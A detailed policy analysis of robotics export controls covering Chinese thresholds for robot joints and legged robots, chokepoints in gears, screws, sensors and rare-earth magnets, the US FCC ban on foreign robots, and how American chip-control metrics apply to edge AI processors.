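### Putting joints and robots through the tests

A joint with a maximum torque of 220 N·m and a mass of 2.0 kg has a torque density of 110 N·m/kg. It exceeds both thresholds, but small changes would take it out of the entry.

| Joint (invented) | Maximum torque | Mass | Torque density | Exceeds both thresholds? |
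|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 220 N·m | 2.0 kg | 110 N·m/kg | yes |
| Heavier housing | 220 N·m | 2.3 kg | about 96 N·m/kg | no |
| Torque capped | 200 N·m | 2.0 kg | 100 N·m/kg | no |
| Smaller and lighter | 180 N·m | 1.4 kg | about 129 N·m/kg | no |

The entry covers only joints with more than 200 N·m of torque and more than 100 N·m/kg of torque density, so the capped joint, which has exactly those values, is not covered. The last joint has the highest torque density of the four, but its torque is too low for it to be covered.

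Real products resemble that last joint. CubeMars, a Chinese maker of motors for research robots, advertises a module called the AK80-64 with a peak torque of 120 N·m and a mass of 850 grams, or about 141 N·m/kg. If meeting one threshold were enough, as in the STAR Market Daily account, this module would meet the performance test and many research laboratories would be affected. Under the actual text, its torque is well below the threshold.

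At the other end, Unitree advertises a torque of 360 N·m, or 189 N·m per kilogram, for the strongest joint in its H1 humanoid, which implies that the joint weighs about 1.9 kilograms. Both figures far exceed their thresholds, but the H1 has two legs.

The manufacturers' published specifications give a rough idea of which finished robots need a licence.

| Robot | Published figures | Conditions it appears to meet |
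|---|---|---|
| Unitree B2, four legs | over 6 m/s (21.6 km/h); over 20 km without load | speed, range |
| Unitree A2, four legs | 5 m/s (18 km/h); 20 km without load, 12.5 km with 25 kg | range, if measured without load |
| Unitree Go2, four legs | up to 5 m/s; climbs about 16 cm | neither speed nor climb |
| Deep Robotics X30, four legs | 4 m/s (14.4 km/h); works up to 55°C | temperature |
| Deep Robotics Lynx M20, wheel-legged | 5 m/s; works up to 55°C; climbs 80 cm | temperature, climb |
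| Unitree H1, two legs | 3.3 m/s (11.9 km/h) | exempt from the robot entry |

The A2 exceeds the range threshold when it walks unloaded but falls below it with a 25-kilogram load, and the announcement specifies only "maximum" range. That most naturally means the unloaded range, but a manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer the loaded figure, which puts the robot below the threshold. Deep Robotics could avoid the control more simply for the X30 by rating it to 54°C, without changing any parts, provided officials rely on the data sheet rather than a test.

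Some of the thresholds are also quite low. Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, walks at only 1.6 metres a second, but its published maximum step of 30 centimetres would be enough to bring it under the rules if it were made in China.

The thresholds separate small robots from large ones reasonably well. According to Counterpoint Research figures cited by 易, more than 70 percent of the four-legged robots Unitree shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and education. Most of those robots are probably small enough to escape the controls. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs, including those sold within China, will bring in about 10 percent of Unitree's revenue this year.

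The thresholds do much less to separate military buyers from civilian ones. 易 points out that the controlled features overlap with the selling points of robots for power-line inspection, mines, chemical plants and fire services, where buyers want long range, heavy loads and tolerance of extreme conditions. About 40 percent of the nearly 35,000 four-legged robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, or roughly 14,000, went to industry. Chinese companies had more than 90 percent of the market. Under the thresholds, many of the industrial robots go to a licensing officer, who has to judge the buyer.

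That may be workable at current volumes. Deep Robotics sold only 681 X-series robots in 2025, at an average price of 287,500 yuan, and some of those stayed in China. According to guidance from the Beijing authorities, the ministry should normally decide within 45 working days of accepting an application, excluding some special reviews. A nine-week wait is tolerable for a power company planning an inspection programme but could be a real nuisance for one that needs a spare joint.

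### American, European and Wassenaar lists

A German or American company that made the 220 N·m joint would probably find no matching entry on its own country's list. The main robot entry on the Wassenaar list, which the EU and the United States both reproduce as 2B007, covers robots built for explosive-munitions environments, intense radiation or altitudes above 30,000 metres. It has no criteria for speed, torque or number of legs. The looser American entry for robots that adapt to sensor readings has no torque criterion either.

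The lists do include some bearings. The general entry requires both very fine tolerances and either beryllium or monel, a nickel-copper alloy, but robot joints normally have steel bearings. Another entry, which comes from missile controls, covers small steel ball bearings of the highest precision class, which few robot joints need. Neither strain wave gears nor complete joints appear to have their own entry on any of the three lists, though catch-all controls still apply.

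Russia is an exception. Since 2023 the United States has required licences for exports to Russia and Belarus of everything in chapter 84 of the customs tariff, which includes gearboxes, bearings and robots. China's announcement lists reference customs codes from the same chapter for its controlled robots and joints. A manufacturer can't avoid a rule based on customs codes by making a weaker gear, because every gear needs a licence regardless of performance. But such a rule also covers nearly all ordinary trade in machinery. The United States can accept that with Russia because it wants little trade there, but could hardly accept it with China.

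### Designing below the thresholds

Manufacturers have long responded to thresholds by making goods that fall just below them. Nvidia's slower chips for China and the "slow video" thermal cameras are examples, and weapons makers have done the same. Russia and India advertised their BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among countries that export missile technology. After India joined the regime in 2016, the partners extended the range well beyond 300 kilometres, so the design was evidently capable of more than the advertised range.

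China's robot entry is fairly resistant to this, because one condition is enough to trigger it. To sell the B2 without a licence, Unitree would have to bring it under all seven thresholds. That would make the robot slower, shorten its range and leave it unable to climb a tall kerb, and an inspection company might not want it. The joint entry, by contrast, covers only joints that meet all three tests, so a maker can avoid it by failing whichever test is cheapest to fail.

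The cheapest way to keep a joint below the torque threshold may be to change its software. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to its current, which the drive electronics limit. The maker of the 220 N·m joint could cap it at 200 N·m by changing a setting, giving up 9 percent of its torque, and a skilled buyer could remove the cap after delivery. The announcement does not define maximum torque, so it is unclear whether officials should go by the setting or by what the hardware can do. They would be wise to choose the hardware. It is also unclear how long the joint must sustain that torque, since a motor can produce far more torque for a second than it can for an hour without overheating.

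Adding weight is cruder but just as effective. Another 200 grams of metal in the housing lowers the same joint's torque density to exactly 100 N·m/kg. A robot with twelve such joints would be 2.4 kilograms heavier, and the buyer could leave the extra metal in place or machine it off. An exporter could also ship the motor and gear without the drive electronics and argue that the result is not an integrated joint.

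This matters because armies don't need joints far stronger than those civilians buy. An army would hardly notice a 9 percent loss of torque, and for some tasks it may not need large robots at all. Gao warns that large numbers of cheap four-legged robots could carry out complex attacks, and most cheap robots are light enough for the thresholds to exempt them. Only the technology entry, which includes an item on coordinating groups of robots, addresses that danger directly.

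The case for thresholds is that the alternatives are worse. Under a rule against "joints suitable for military robots", exporters and customs officers would have to guess or argue about which joints were covered. With a numerical threshold, toy makers can see that their joints fall below it and ignore the rules.

Exporters must declare the specifications of joints and robots that come close to the thresholds, so China can also monitor exports just below them. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reports that customs had already made a general change to the declaration form in April, adding two fields for goods under prohibitions or restrictions, which exporters must complete when they apply.

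If shipments of joints start to cluster at 195 or 200 N·m, the ministry should be able to see this from the declarations and lower the threshold. BIS had no comparable declarations to warn it, and took a year to fix the gap in its rules that Nvidia had used. The weakness is that the announcement does not define "close", so an exporter could decide that 180 N·m is not close to 200 and declare nothing.

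Better data would not solve the problem of shared parts. Unitree gives the same maximum joint torque, 360 N·m, for the B2 robot dog and the H1 humanoid. If both use one joint design, it is unclear whether Unitree specially designed it for the controlled robot dog or the exempt humanoid. The announcement does not define "specially designed", but American law generally excludes a part from that category if an equivalent part is already in production for an uncontrolled product. Under a test like that, a joint could go uncontrolled simply because a humanoid on sale uses it too. China's ministry may take a stricter view, but a buyer could still import finished humanoids and remove their joints. That would be an expensive way to build a robot dog, though perhaps not too expensive for an army that wanted only a few. Lowering the torque threshold would not prevent this, since the humanoid needs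 no licence at any torque.

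## Gears, screws and magnets: which countries can withhold them

Controlling exports of joints above a torque threshold slows a foreign army only if it cannot get an equivalent joint elsewhere, which depends on the joint's parts. A part is a chokepoint if few firms make it, a newcomer would need years to match them, and a robot built without it would be clearly worse. ASML's lithography machines meet the equivalent conditions in chipmaking. Withholding a part that meets only one or two of these conditions may disrupt buyers for a few months, but probably won't cause a lasting delay.

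In early 2025, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told a commission that advises Congress on China that Chinese robot makers still relied on foreign strain wave gears, roller screws and torque sensors (Cheung, 2025, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Cheung recommended export controls on robotic actuators, in cooperation with Japan, Germany and South Korea. Less than two years later, the case for controlling gears and sensors looks much weaker.

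### Strain wave gears

The most fragile part of a strain wave gear is the flexspline, a thin steel cup that flexes as the motor turns. Every turn of the motor bends each point on the cup twice. Laifual Drive, a Chinese maker, said in a June 2026 stock-exchange filing that its gears have a service life of more than 10,000 hours. At 2,000 revolutions a minute, 10,000 hours amounts to about 2.4 billion bends, and a speck of impurity in the steel can start a crack.

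曾 and 阮 (2025), analysts at the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities, describe two other obstacles in *谐波减速器*. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that has long led the market, holds patents on the best-known tooth shape. Chinese firms have designed their own, but in May 2025 these still meshed less efficiently and wore out sooner. The machines that cut the teeth were also mostly imported.

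Estimates of Harmonic Drive's market share differ widely. Cheung put it at 80 percent of the international market. CSET's *RFI Response*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, cites Cheung for the same figure. China Brief's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, published by Jamestown in October 2025, puts the share at about 85 percent for 2023. It also gives the Chinese firm Leaderdrive 15 percent for that year, which leaves nothing for the smaller makers the article mentions. The Soochow analysts' figure of 58 percent of global revenue in 2024 seems more believable.

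Harmonic Drive's share of the Chinese market is a better guide to what Japan could withhold, and it has shrunk a great deal. It was 38 percent in 2022, according to China Brief. Laifual's draft prospectus of May 2026 gives 2025 figures for gears sold for robots in China. The prospectus describes competitors without naming them, but the Tokyo-listed firm founded in 1970 is evidently Harmonic Drive. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* identifies the market leader as Leaderdrive.

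| Maker | Gears sold | Share of units | Share of revenue | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive (China) | 374,000 | 27.5% | 27.6% | about 960 yuan |
| Laifual (China) | 291,000 | 21.4% | 12.9% | about 570 yuan |
| Harmonic Drive (Japan) | 60,000 | 4.4% | 8.8% | about 1,900 yuan |

Laifual paid a consultancy for these numbers, and the 2022 figure may cover a wider market, so the fall from 38 percent is only approximate. The direction is still hard to doubt, because Laifual's average price fell by nearly 30 percent between 2023 and 2025. Gasgoo reports that the company cut prices deliberately to win market share, which a firm struggling to make the part at all would not do.

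Harmonic Drive still charges about twice as much as Leaderdrive and more than three times as much as Laifual. Some buyers evidently think its precision or durability is worth the money. Only two Chinese firms had reached mass delivery of gears for humanoids by the end of 2025, and Gasgoo says a newcomer needs at least three to five years to reach stable mass production. China's leading firms have already reached that stage. The Bamboo Works' *A deep dive into China’s humanoid robot industry* reports that Leaderdrive shipped 500,000 gears for all uses in 2025 and aims for 800,000 in 2026.

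Robots also use RV gears, a stiffer and heavier type found in the base and shoulder of large factory arms. Nabtesco, another Japanese firm, says it has about 60 percent of the world market for gears in medium and large robot joints. The chief scientist of a Chinese competitor, quoted by China Brief, said China now makes over 80 percent of the RV gears it uses but imports about 90 percent of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan.

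Those machine tools are a better candidate for a chokepoint than any finished gear, as Flynn's argument about chipmaking equipment would suggest. But an installed gear-cutting machine works for many years. A Japanese ban on new machines would slow the growth of Chinese gear production but leave existing output mostly intact until those already in use needed spare parts that only their makers could supply.

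### Screws, bearings and sensors

Some actuators push instead of turning. A humanoid's thigh, for instance, may contain a motor that spins a screw to drive a rod in and out. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers sit between the screw and the nut around it. The rollers touch the threads at many more points than the balls in an ordinary ball screw do, so a roller screw can carry heavier loads and survive more shocks.

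Each roller in a planetary roller screw has to match the others almost perfectly, or a few of them take the whole load and wear out. Cheung describes dozens of production steps, including heat treatment and grinding, that depend on skilled workers and specialised machines. Japanese and European firms held about 90 percent of China's market for these screws in 2022. China Brief reports that four out of five were still imported in 2023, though Chinese firms such as Nanjing Technology and Equipment Manufacturing had begun to compete.

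These screws come closest to Cheung's original picture. China Brief still listed high-end screws among China's dependencies in October 2025. China also depends on foreign suppliers for the most precise ball screws. KGG, a Chinese screw maker, says on its website that Chinese firms supply less than 30 percent of the top grade, which is used in machine tools and semiconductor equipment.

But few robots need roller screws yet. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* estimates that factories worldwide made about 15,710 of them for humanoids in 2025, roughly one for each humanoid shipped. Tesla's Optimus was designed with 14 joints that push, and if every one used a roller screw, that output would equip about 1,100 robots. Most humanoids must therefore have used few or none, generally because all their joints rotate. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot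 Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* forecasts that cheaper ball screws will replace some roller screws in joints that bear no load.

A ban on roller screws could still hurt designs that depend on them, and it might hurt more in a few years if humanoids take on heavier work. For now, a Chinese firm that lost its supplier could redesign the leg to work without them. Four-legged robots, which armies have shown the most interest in, mostly use rotating joints instead.

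Precision bearings are harder to judge because little is known about who makes them for robots. CSET told the Commerce Department that the robot industry lacks comprehensive supply data, partly because private companies have no reason to publish their parts lists. A joint may contain a crossed-roller bearing, which takes loads from several directions at once, and a strain wave gear needs a thin, flexible bearing that bends with the cup. Both require very round rollers and hard, clean steel. Japanese and European firms such as NSK, SKF and Schaeffler have a strong position in precision bearings generally, but their share of the robot market is unclear.

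Prices do not suggest that humanoid robot bearings are a chokepoint. According to GII's market summary *人形機器人軸承*, the average price of a bearing fell from about $30 in 2021 to $18 in 2025, while demand rose very quickly. A shortage of capable makers would normally push prices up. The evidence is weak, though, because some of the fall may come from cheaper types of bearing taking a larger share.

Torque sensors measure how hard a joint or hand is pushing. Most contain strain gauges, thin strips whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath them stretches. A six-axis sensor measures force in three directions and twisting around three axes. It is hard to make because a load on one axis also disturbs the readings for the other five, and the maker must correct for this without making the sensor fragile or insensitive. ATI Industrial Automation, an American firm, leads the world market,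 so this is one part whose export the United States could restrict without Japan's or Germany's agreement.

Cheung testified that Chinese sensors still had worse sensitivity, overload resistance and interference. By October, China Brief reported that a Chinese firm, Kunwei, could make sensors good enough for humanoid and surgical robots at 30 percent lower cost than ATI's equivalents. Another firm, Link-touch, reportedly shipped 70,000 six-axis sensors in the first half of 2025, over 95 percent of all domestic shipments.

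That last claim comes from a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and the number looks high. A humanoid with sensors in both wrists and both ankles needs four, so a year's global production of about 15,000 humanoids would need only 60,000. Link-touch may have sold many for use in other kinds of robots. Even if the real figure were half as large, Chinese robot makers would have a domestic source for most of what they need. Many walking robots also have no such sensors in their legs and instead estimate torque from the motor's current.

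China still depends on foreign robots despite its progress in making parts. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China makes 57 percent of its industrial robots at home, up from about a quarter a decade ago. In car factories, where precision and reliability matter a lot, the figure is only 31 percent. Foreign suppliers could therefore still disrupt Chinese manufacturing, though they have much less leverage over the production of robot dogs.

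### Magnets, where China is the supplier

A stronger permanent magnet gives an electric motor more torque for the same weight. The strongest common type contains neodymium, iron and boron. It loses strength as it heats up, so makers often add dysprosium or terbium for motors that run hot, such as those in a robot leg under heavy load. Both are rare earths, a group of 17 metals.

These metals are less rare than their name implies, but they are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of repeated steps. Separation plants are expensive and polluting, and a new one can take years to produce metal that is pure enough. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it. Cheaper ferrite magnets are much weaker, so a joint using them would have to be bigger and heavier. Rare-earth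 magnets therefore meet all three conditions, at least for now, and China controls their supply.

China used this position in April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Neodymium magnets without any of the seven needed no licence. The ministry reviewed applications one by one, and foreign factories soon ran short, even though the rule was not formally a ban. China exported about 1,240 tonnes of magnets in May 2025, 74 percent less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. European buyers were paying around $850 a kilogram for dysprosium, three times the price before the controls.

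Elon Musk told investors on 22 April 2025 that the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, because actuators in its arms use permanent magnets, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. Musk had hoped to build several thousand of the robots that year. Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, according to Omdia research figures cited in the Associated Press article *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026). Tesla was also having trouble with the robot's hands and forearms, so the magnets probably explain only part of the shortfall.

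Humanoids use a tiny share of the world's magnets. If each one contains about 3 kilograms (estimates vary), 15,000 of them need 45 tonnes. The United States imported more than ten times that amount from China in August 2026. A general shortage would therefore be a clumsy way to stop American companies from making humanoids, since Tesla could outbid a maker of loudspeakers. Licensing by buyer avoids this problem because China can approve magnets for a car factory and refuse them for a robot factory. It asks for enough information about each buyer to distinguish the two kinds of factory.

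Exports began to recover in the summer of 2025, after talks in which China agreed to speed up approvals. But in October China added five more elements and some processing technology to its controls, and claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States does with chips. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused the October measures for a year in November 2025, after a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January. Global Rift notes that the April 2025 licence requirement was not part of the pause and remains in force.

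China can therefore export many magnets while keeping the means to stop them. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reports that China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even as it held down supplies to the United States and placed new restrictions on Japan. According to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 20 percent below July and 13 percent below a year earlier. The drop came just before another Trump-Xi summit and may have been political, but one month of trade data could also reflect the timing of a few large orders.

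Statistics for rare earths as a whole can give a different impression. ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) reports that China's rare-earth exports fell by 8.7 percent by volume in the first ten months of 2026, but that total doesn't measure magnet exports, and robot makers have little use for unprocessed metal. If China sells less metal and more finished magnets, foreign motor makers become more dependent on it, because they lose the chance to make their own.

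The magnet controls have been a very effective bargaining tool. They hurt quickly, and China could ease them without repealing anything. They are less suited to cutting off supply permanently, because high prices and repeated scares give other countries a reason to pay for mines and magnet factories that would otherwise lose money. China may have limited the damage to its own position by restoring supply before too many customers committed to alternatives.

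### China and Japan

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, for military uses, and for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the last category lets China block sales to a civilian company if the company's products might be repurposed for defence. The goods affected include rare-earth magnets, tungsten, carbon fibre, sensors and lasers. In February China followed the ban with lists naming specific Japanese organisations as targets.

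The announcement also applies to companies outside both countries. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese firm that passes on Chinese magnets to a Japanese shipyard could be fined up to ten times the illegal turnover or put on China's list of unreliable entities. China can enforce this most easily against firms that want to keep buying from it. Many do, so the threat has some effect even where Chinese inspectors cannot go.

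Japan also supplies much of the equipment for China's gear factories, so each country makes something that the other's robot industry needs. A Japanese motor maker without Chinese magnets would have trouble quickly, perhaps within weeks if its stocks were low, while a Chinese gear maker without new Japanese machines would be affected mainly when it tried to expand. This favours China in a short dispute. Japan's position in a long one would be stronger than it looks, since precision machine tools may be as hard to copy as a refinery is to build.

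The United States has less leverage over mechanical parts. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* calculates that a robot arm of the same design costs about 2.2 times as much to build there as in China, and that even parts with American labels rely heavily on foreign inputs. It also says Unitree's G1 humanoid contains no American components. That cannot be true of the research version, which Unitree sells with an Nvidia computer, but it may be true of the mechanical parts. According to CSET, no country has a complete robot supply chain of its own. China, however, is closer to having one than the United States is.

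### When another country will sell

If Japan had stopped all sales of strain wave gears to China at the start of 2026, Chinese robot makers would have lost about 60,000 gears a year, based on 2025 figures. Laifual plans to use money from its stock-market listing to add capacity for 800,000 a year. Once running, the new lines could make 60,000 gears in under a month. A few demanding customers would have had to accept a worse gear, and Harmonic Drive would have lost its Chinese business permanently.

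Controlling roller screws would require a coalition of supplier countries. Cheung's list of leading suppliers includes THK and NSK in Japan, Rollvis and GSA in Switzerland, Ewellix in Sweden and Rexroth in Germany. If every government except the Swiss one banned sales to China, the Swiss firms would receive the orders their competitors had to refuse. They could not fill all of those orders immediately, but they would have a strong reason to build another factory. The other countries would lose sales while China kept a supplier. Because each government can foresee this, none has much reason to act first.

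American law can sometimes close such gaps through the foreign direct product rule, because much of the world's chipmaking depends on American equipment and software. The rule would probably reach fewer screw factories, because their specialised grinding machines come largely from Japan and Europe. Washington would therefore have to persuade those governments instead of threatening their firms.

Russia could block an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which seems the natural forum because all four governments with screw makers belong to it. Russia is also a member, so it would have to approve the control. It has no reason to do so, because its own weapons factories want these machine parts and the United States already tries to keep them from it. It can also refuse without explaining itself or offering anything in return.

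Some Wassenaar members have started to adopt controls based on the same technical text without Russia's consent. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and certain metal 3D printers, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. This method is quicker than Wassenaar and could extend to roller screws or gear-grinding machines. But each government must still pass its own rule, and China, which makes a growing share of the parts, would be the target of the controls rather than a participant.

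China's own controls have the same limit. Its rules on strong joints, announced in November, would deny little to a foreign army that could buy Japanese gears, German motors and American robot dogs. Magnets are the exception, because almost every other country that might supply them would first need a source of refined dysprosium outside China.

### The American ban on imported robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the US government considers a security risk. Almost any device that transmits a radio signal needs the commission's authorisation before a company can import or sell it, and listed equipment cannot get it. The stated reasons were that foreign robots could collect data on Americans or be controlled remotely by a hostile government, and that relying on them leaves the United States vulnerable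 to supply disruptions.

The ban restricts imports, so it does not affect sales of gears, chips and software to China. Companies may keep selling robot models that are already authorised. Fixed factory arms are exempt, which spares American car makers that depend on Japanese and European machines.

The ban applies to every foreign country, although most news coverage presented it as a measure against China. Cleary Trade Watch explains that a robot counts as foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and more than 65 percent of its component cost is domestic, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. A humanoid assembled in Texas from $20,000 worth of parts would count as foreign if $7,000 or more of that went on imported joints, sensors and batteries. Its maker could ask the Pentagon for an exemption, but would have to disclose its ownership and supply chain and provide a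 schedule for moving production to America.

The rule therefore makes cooperation with allies harder. Cheung wanted Japan, Germany and South Korea to help withhold parts from China. They would now be giving up sales to China to help the United States, which has closed its market to their new mobile robots. A separate proposal in the House defence bill is better targeted, because it would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries but not those made by allies.

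Whether losing the American market will slow Chinese companies depends mostly on how much they were going to sell there. Omdia counted around 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, and China's overall share was roughly 85 percent. Counts of such a new product are unreliable, though nobody doubts that China is well ahead. Laifual's prospectus gives 15,200 for China alone, while Grant-Chapman and colleagues give a world total of about 16,000. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will make nearly 70 percent of the world's humanoids this year.

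Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar quoted by Chan, thinks the ban removes "an important future market" but will not slow China's humanoid development much, because its manufacturers have a large home market and can sell to other countries. State buyers can also make up for some lost sales. China Mobile, a state-backed telecoms company, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others in 2025.

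The effect could be larger because of who Unitree's American customers are. Its cheap robots had become standard equipment in American university laboratories, and in June 2026 Nvidia presented a reference design for humanoids that uses a Unitree body. Researchers who write software for a robot make it more useful to its other owners. If American laboratories switch to other machines as their current models age, Unitree would lose some of this free software development as well as the sales.

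Li is probably right about the next few years. Chinese firms have plenty of engineers who can write the same software, and the existing models remain on sale. The ban is more likely to help American robot makers than to hold back Chinese ones, though even that help is limited. The FCC's entry for drones covers critical components as well as finished aircraft, but its entry for robots covers only complete machines, so American companies can keep importing Chinese joints as long as the total cost of foreign parts stays below the limit.

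## Edge processors and thermal cameras: when the civilian product is good enough for a weapon

China has most of the leverage over a robot's mechanical parts. The United States is in a stronger position on edge processors and thermal cameras, because American companies design many of the leading processors and have made thermal cameras for decades. But tracking a vehicle from the air takes so little computing that a chip built for a phone or a security camera can do it.

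### What a drone has to compute

A camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers. A detection model multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers. It produces a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. A tracking program then matches the boxes in one image with those in the next, so that the drone keeps following the same truck when another one drives past. The flight software measures how far the box is from the centre of the image and turns the drone until the box is centred again.

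Detection accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. A compact model needs roughly 10 billion operations per image, or 0.3 trillion a second at 30 images a second. Chips seldom reach their advertised speed, so a designer might want one rated at two or three trillion operations a second. The Jetson Orin NX, a module that Nvidia sells for robots and smart cameras, is rated at 50 trillion. That leaves ample computing capacity for a bigger model, which would be better at detecting distant or half-hidden vehicles.

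The module also suits a small aircraft. According to the data sheet from Nvidia (2026), it measures about 7 by 4.5 centimetres and has power settings from 10 to 40 watts. A drone weighing two or three kilograms uses a few hundred watts just to hover, so a processor drawing 15 watts would shorten its flight by perhaps 5 percent.

Humanoid robots need much more computing power to interpret spoken instructions and plan what to do with their hands. Pathak (2025), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*, describes a module for this purpose that can run large embodied models on board and draws up to 130 watts. A control on such modules could therefore plausibly affect advanced humanoids but not small drones.

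### The American measure of a chip

The United States measures AI chips by total processing performance:

total processing performance = dense operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic roughly comparable. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

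The US rule counts only dense performance, but manufacturers often advertise sparse performance. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their rated speed on models in which developers have set some weights to zero in a regular pattern. The Orin NX's well-known figure of 100 trillion operations a second is sparse. Its dense figure is 50 trillion at 8 bits, which gives a score of 400. The dense figures for Thor come from a separate data sheet by Nvidia (2026).

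| Module | Advertised sparse speed (trillions a second) | Dense speed | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB, standard modes | 100 at 8 bits | 50 | 400 |
| Orin NX 16GB, fastest mode | 157 at 8 bits | 78 | 624 |
| Thor T4000 | 1,200 at 4 bits | 600 | 2,400 |
| Thor T5000 | 2,070 at 4 bits | 1,035 | 4,140 |

Nvidia added the Orin NX's fastest mode in December 2024, almost two years after the module went on sale, and existing owners could get it through a software update. A module's score can therefore rise by more than half after export.

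The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the control entry for advanced chips, including its thresholds. The strictest part of the entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower tier starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The limits below 4,800 don't apply to chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so only the 4,800 threshold matters for a robot's processor.

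The Orin NX is far below the threshold, but the more powerful Thor is only 14 percent below it. The rule adds together the performance of all the processing units on a chip, and Thor also has general graphics cores and a small vision accelerator. Including these raises its score to about 4,440, which is still below the threshold. An exporter who mistakenly used the sparse figure would get 8,280 and conclude that Thor needed a licence.

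Thor also depends on the exemption for chips outside data centres. Lithography machines cannot print a single chip much larger than 860 square millimetres, so a one-piece chip that scores 4,140 has a density of at least 4.8. If Nvidia sold the same silicon for data centres, it would need a licence for China. Thor's memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second, compared with about 4,800 for Nvidia's H200, so Pathak's brief is wrong to call it "on par with modern data center accelerators".

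NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) classifies the car version of Thor under export code 4A994.L, not as an advanced chip. That code covers computers containing a chip that can perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. The American control list therefore already covers most edge processors, but only for anti-terrorism reasons, so it has little effect on ordinary sales to China.

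### What a lower threshold would catch

If BIS set a threshold of 400 for every kind of chip in order to require licences for the Orin NX, many ordinary products would approach or exceed it. The scores below are approximate, because manufacturers do not always specify the bit length or whether they mean dense operations.

| Civilian product | Rated speed (trillions a second, taken as 8-bit) | Approximate score |
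|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588, a Chinese chip for smart cameras and displays | 6 | 48 |
| AI unit of a recent iPhone chip | 35 | 280 |
| Slowest AI unit Microsoft accepts for its "Copilot+" laptops | 40 | 320 |
| One of two chips in Tesla's 2019 driving computer | 72 | 576 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card | 121 | 970 |

A threshold of 400 would cover a seven-year-old car computer and a consumer gaming card. Phones and basic laptops would fall below it at first, but newer models would soon exceed it. Qualcomm's latest laptop chips already have AI units rated at 80 trillion operations a second, which gives them a score of 640. BIS would have to raise the threshold regularly or license a growing share of consumer electronics.

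Even this threshold would not stop anyone from getting target-following drones, because a chip rated at 3 trillion operations per second scores only 24. If BIS lowered the threshold to cover that chip, it would also have to control nearly every modern phone and many televisions, doorbells and factory inspection cameras. China makes many of the chips in those products, so American licence requirements would mostly burden American companies.

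A performance threshold works when military users need something that few civilians buy, as is still largely true of the chips that train the biggest AI models. Edge processors are general-purpose goods, and civilian buyers want more performance from them than a small weapon needs, so a chip's speed doesn't indicate who will use it. Heavy robot joints are easier to control with a threshold, since most toys and research robots can use weaker ones.

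Thor is easier to single out. If BIS dropped the exemption for chips outside data centres and kept its existing thresholds, both Thor modules would probably need a licence for China and no Orin NX would. That would fit the proposal by Rush Doshi, a former White House official, to control inference chips for advanced robots. The rule would also cover many car computers and the better gaming cards. BIS has accepted some of these side effects before. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, scores about 5,285, and Nvidia made a slower version for China after the rules of October 2023.

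Whether such a control would slow Chinese robot makers depends on what they could use instead. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip designer, advertises a car processor rated at 560 trillion operations a second, and the Chinese carmaker XPeng builds its humanoid around chips it designed itself. Rated speed is only a rough guide to performance, and much of Nvidia's appeal is its software, so a Chinese robot maker that lost access to Thor would probably spend months rewriting code. But the American lead looks much smaller in edge processors than in data-centre chips.

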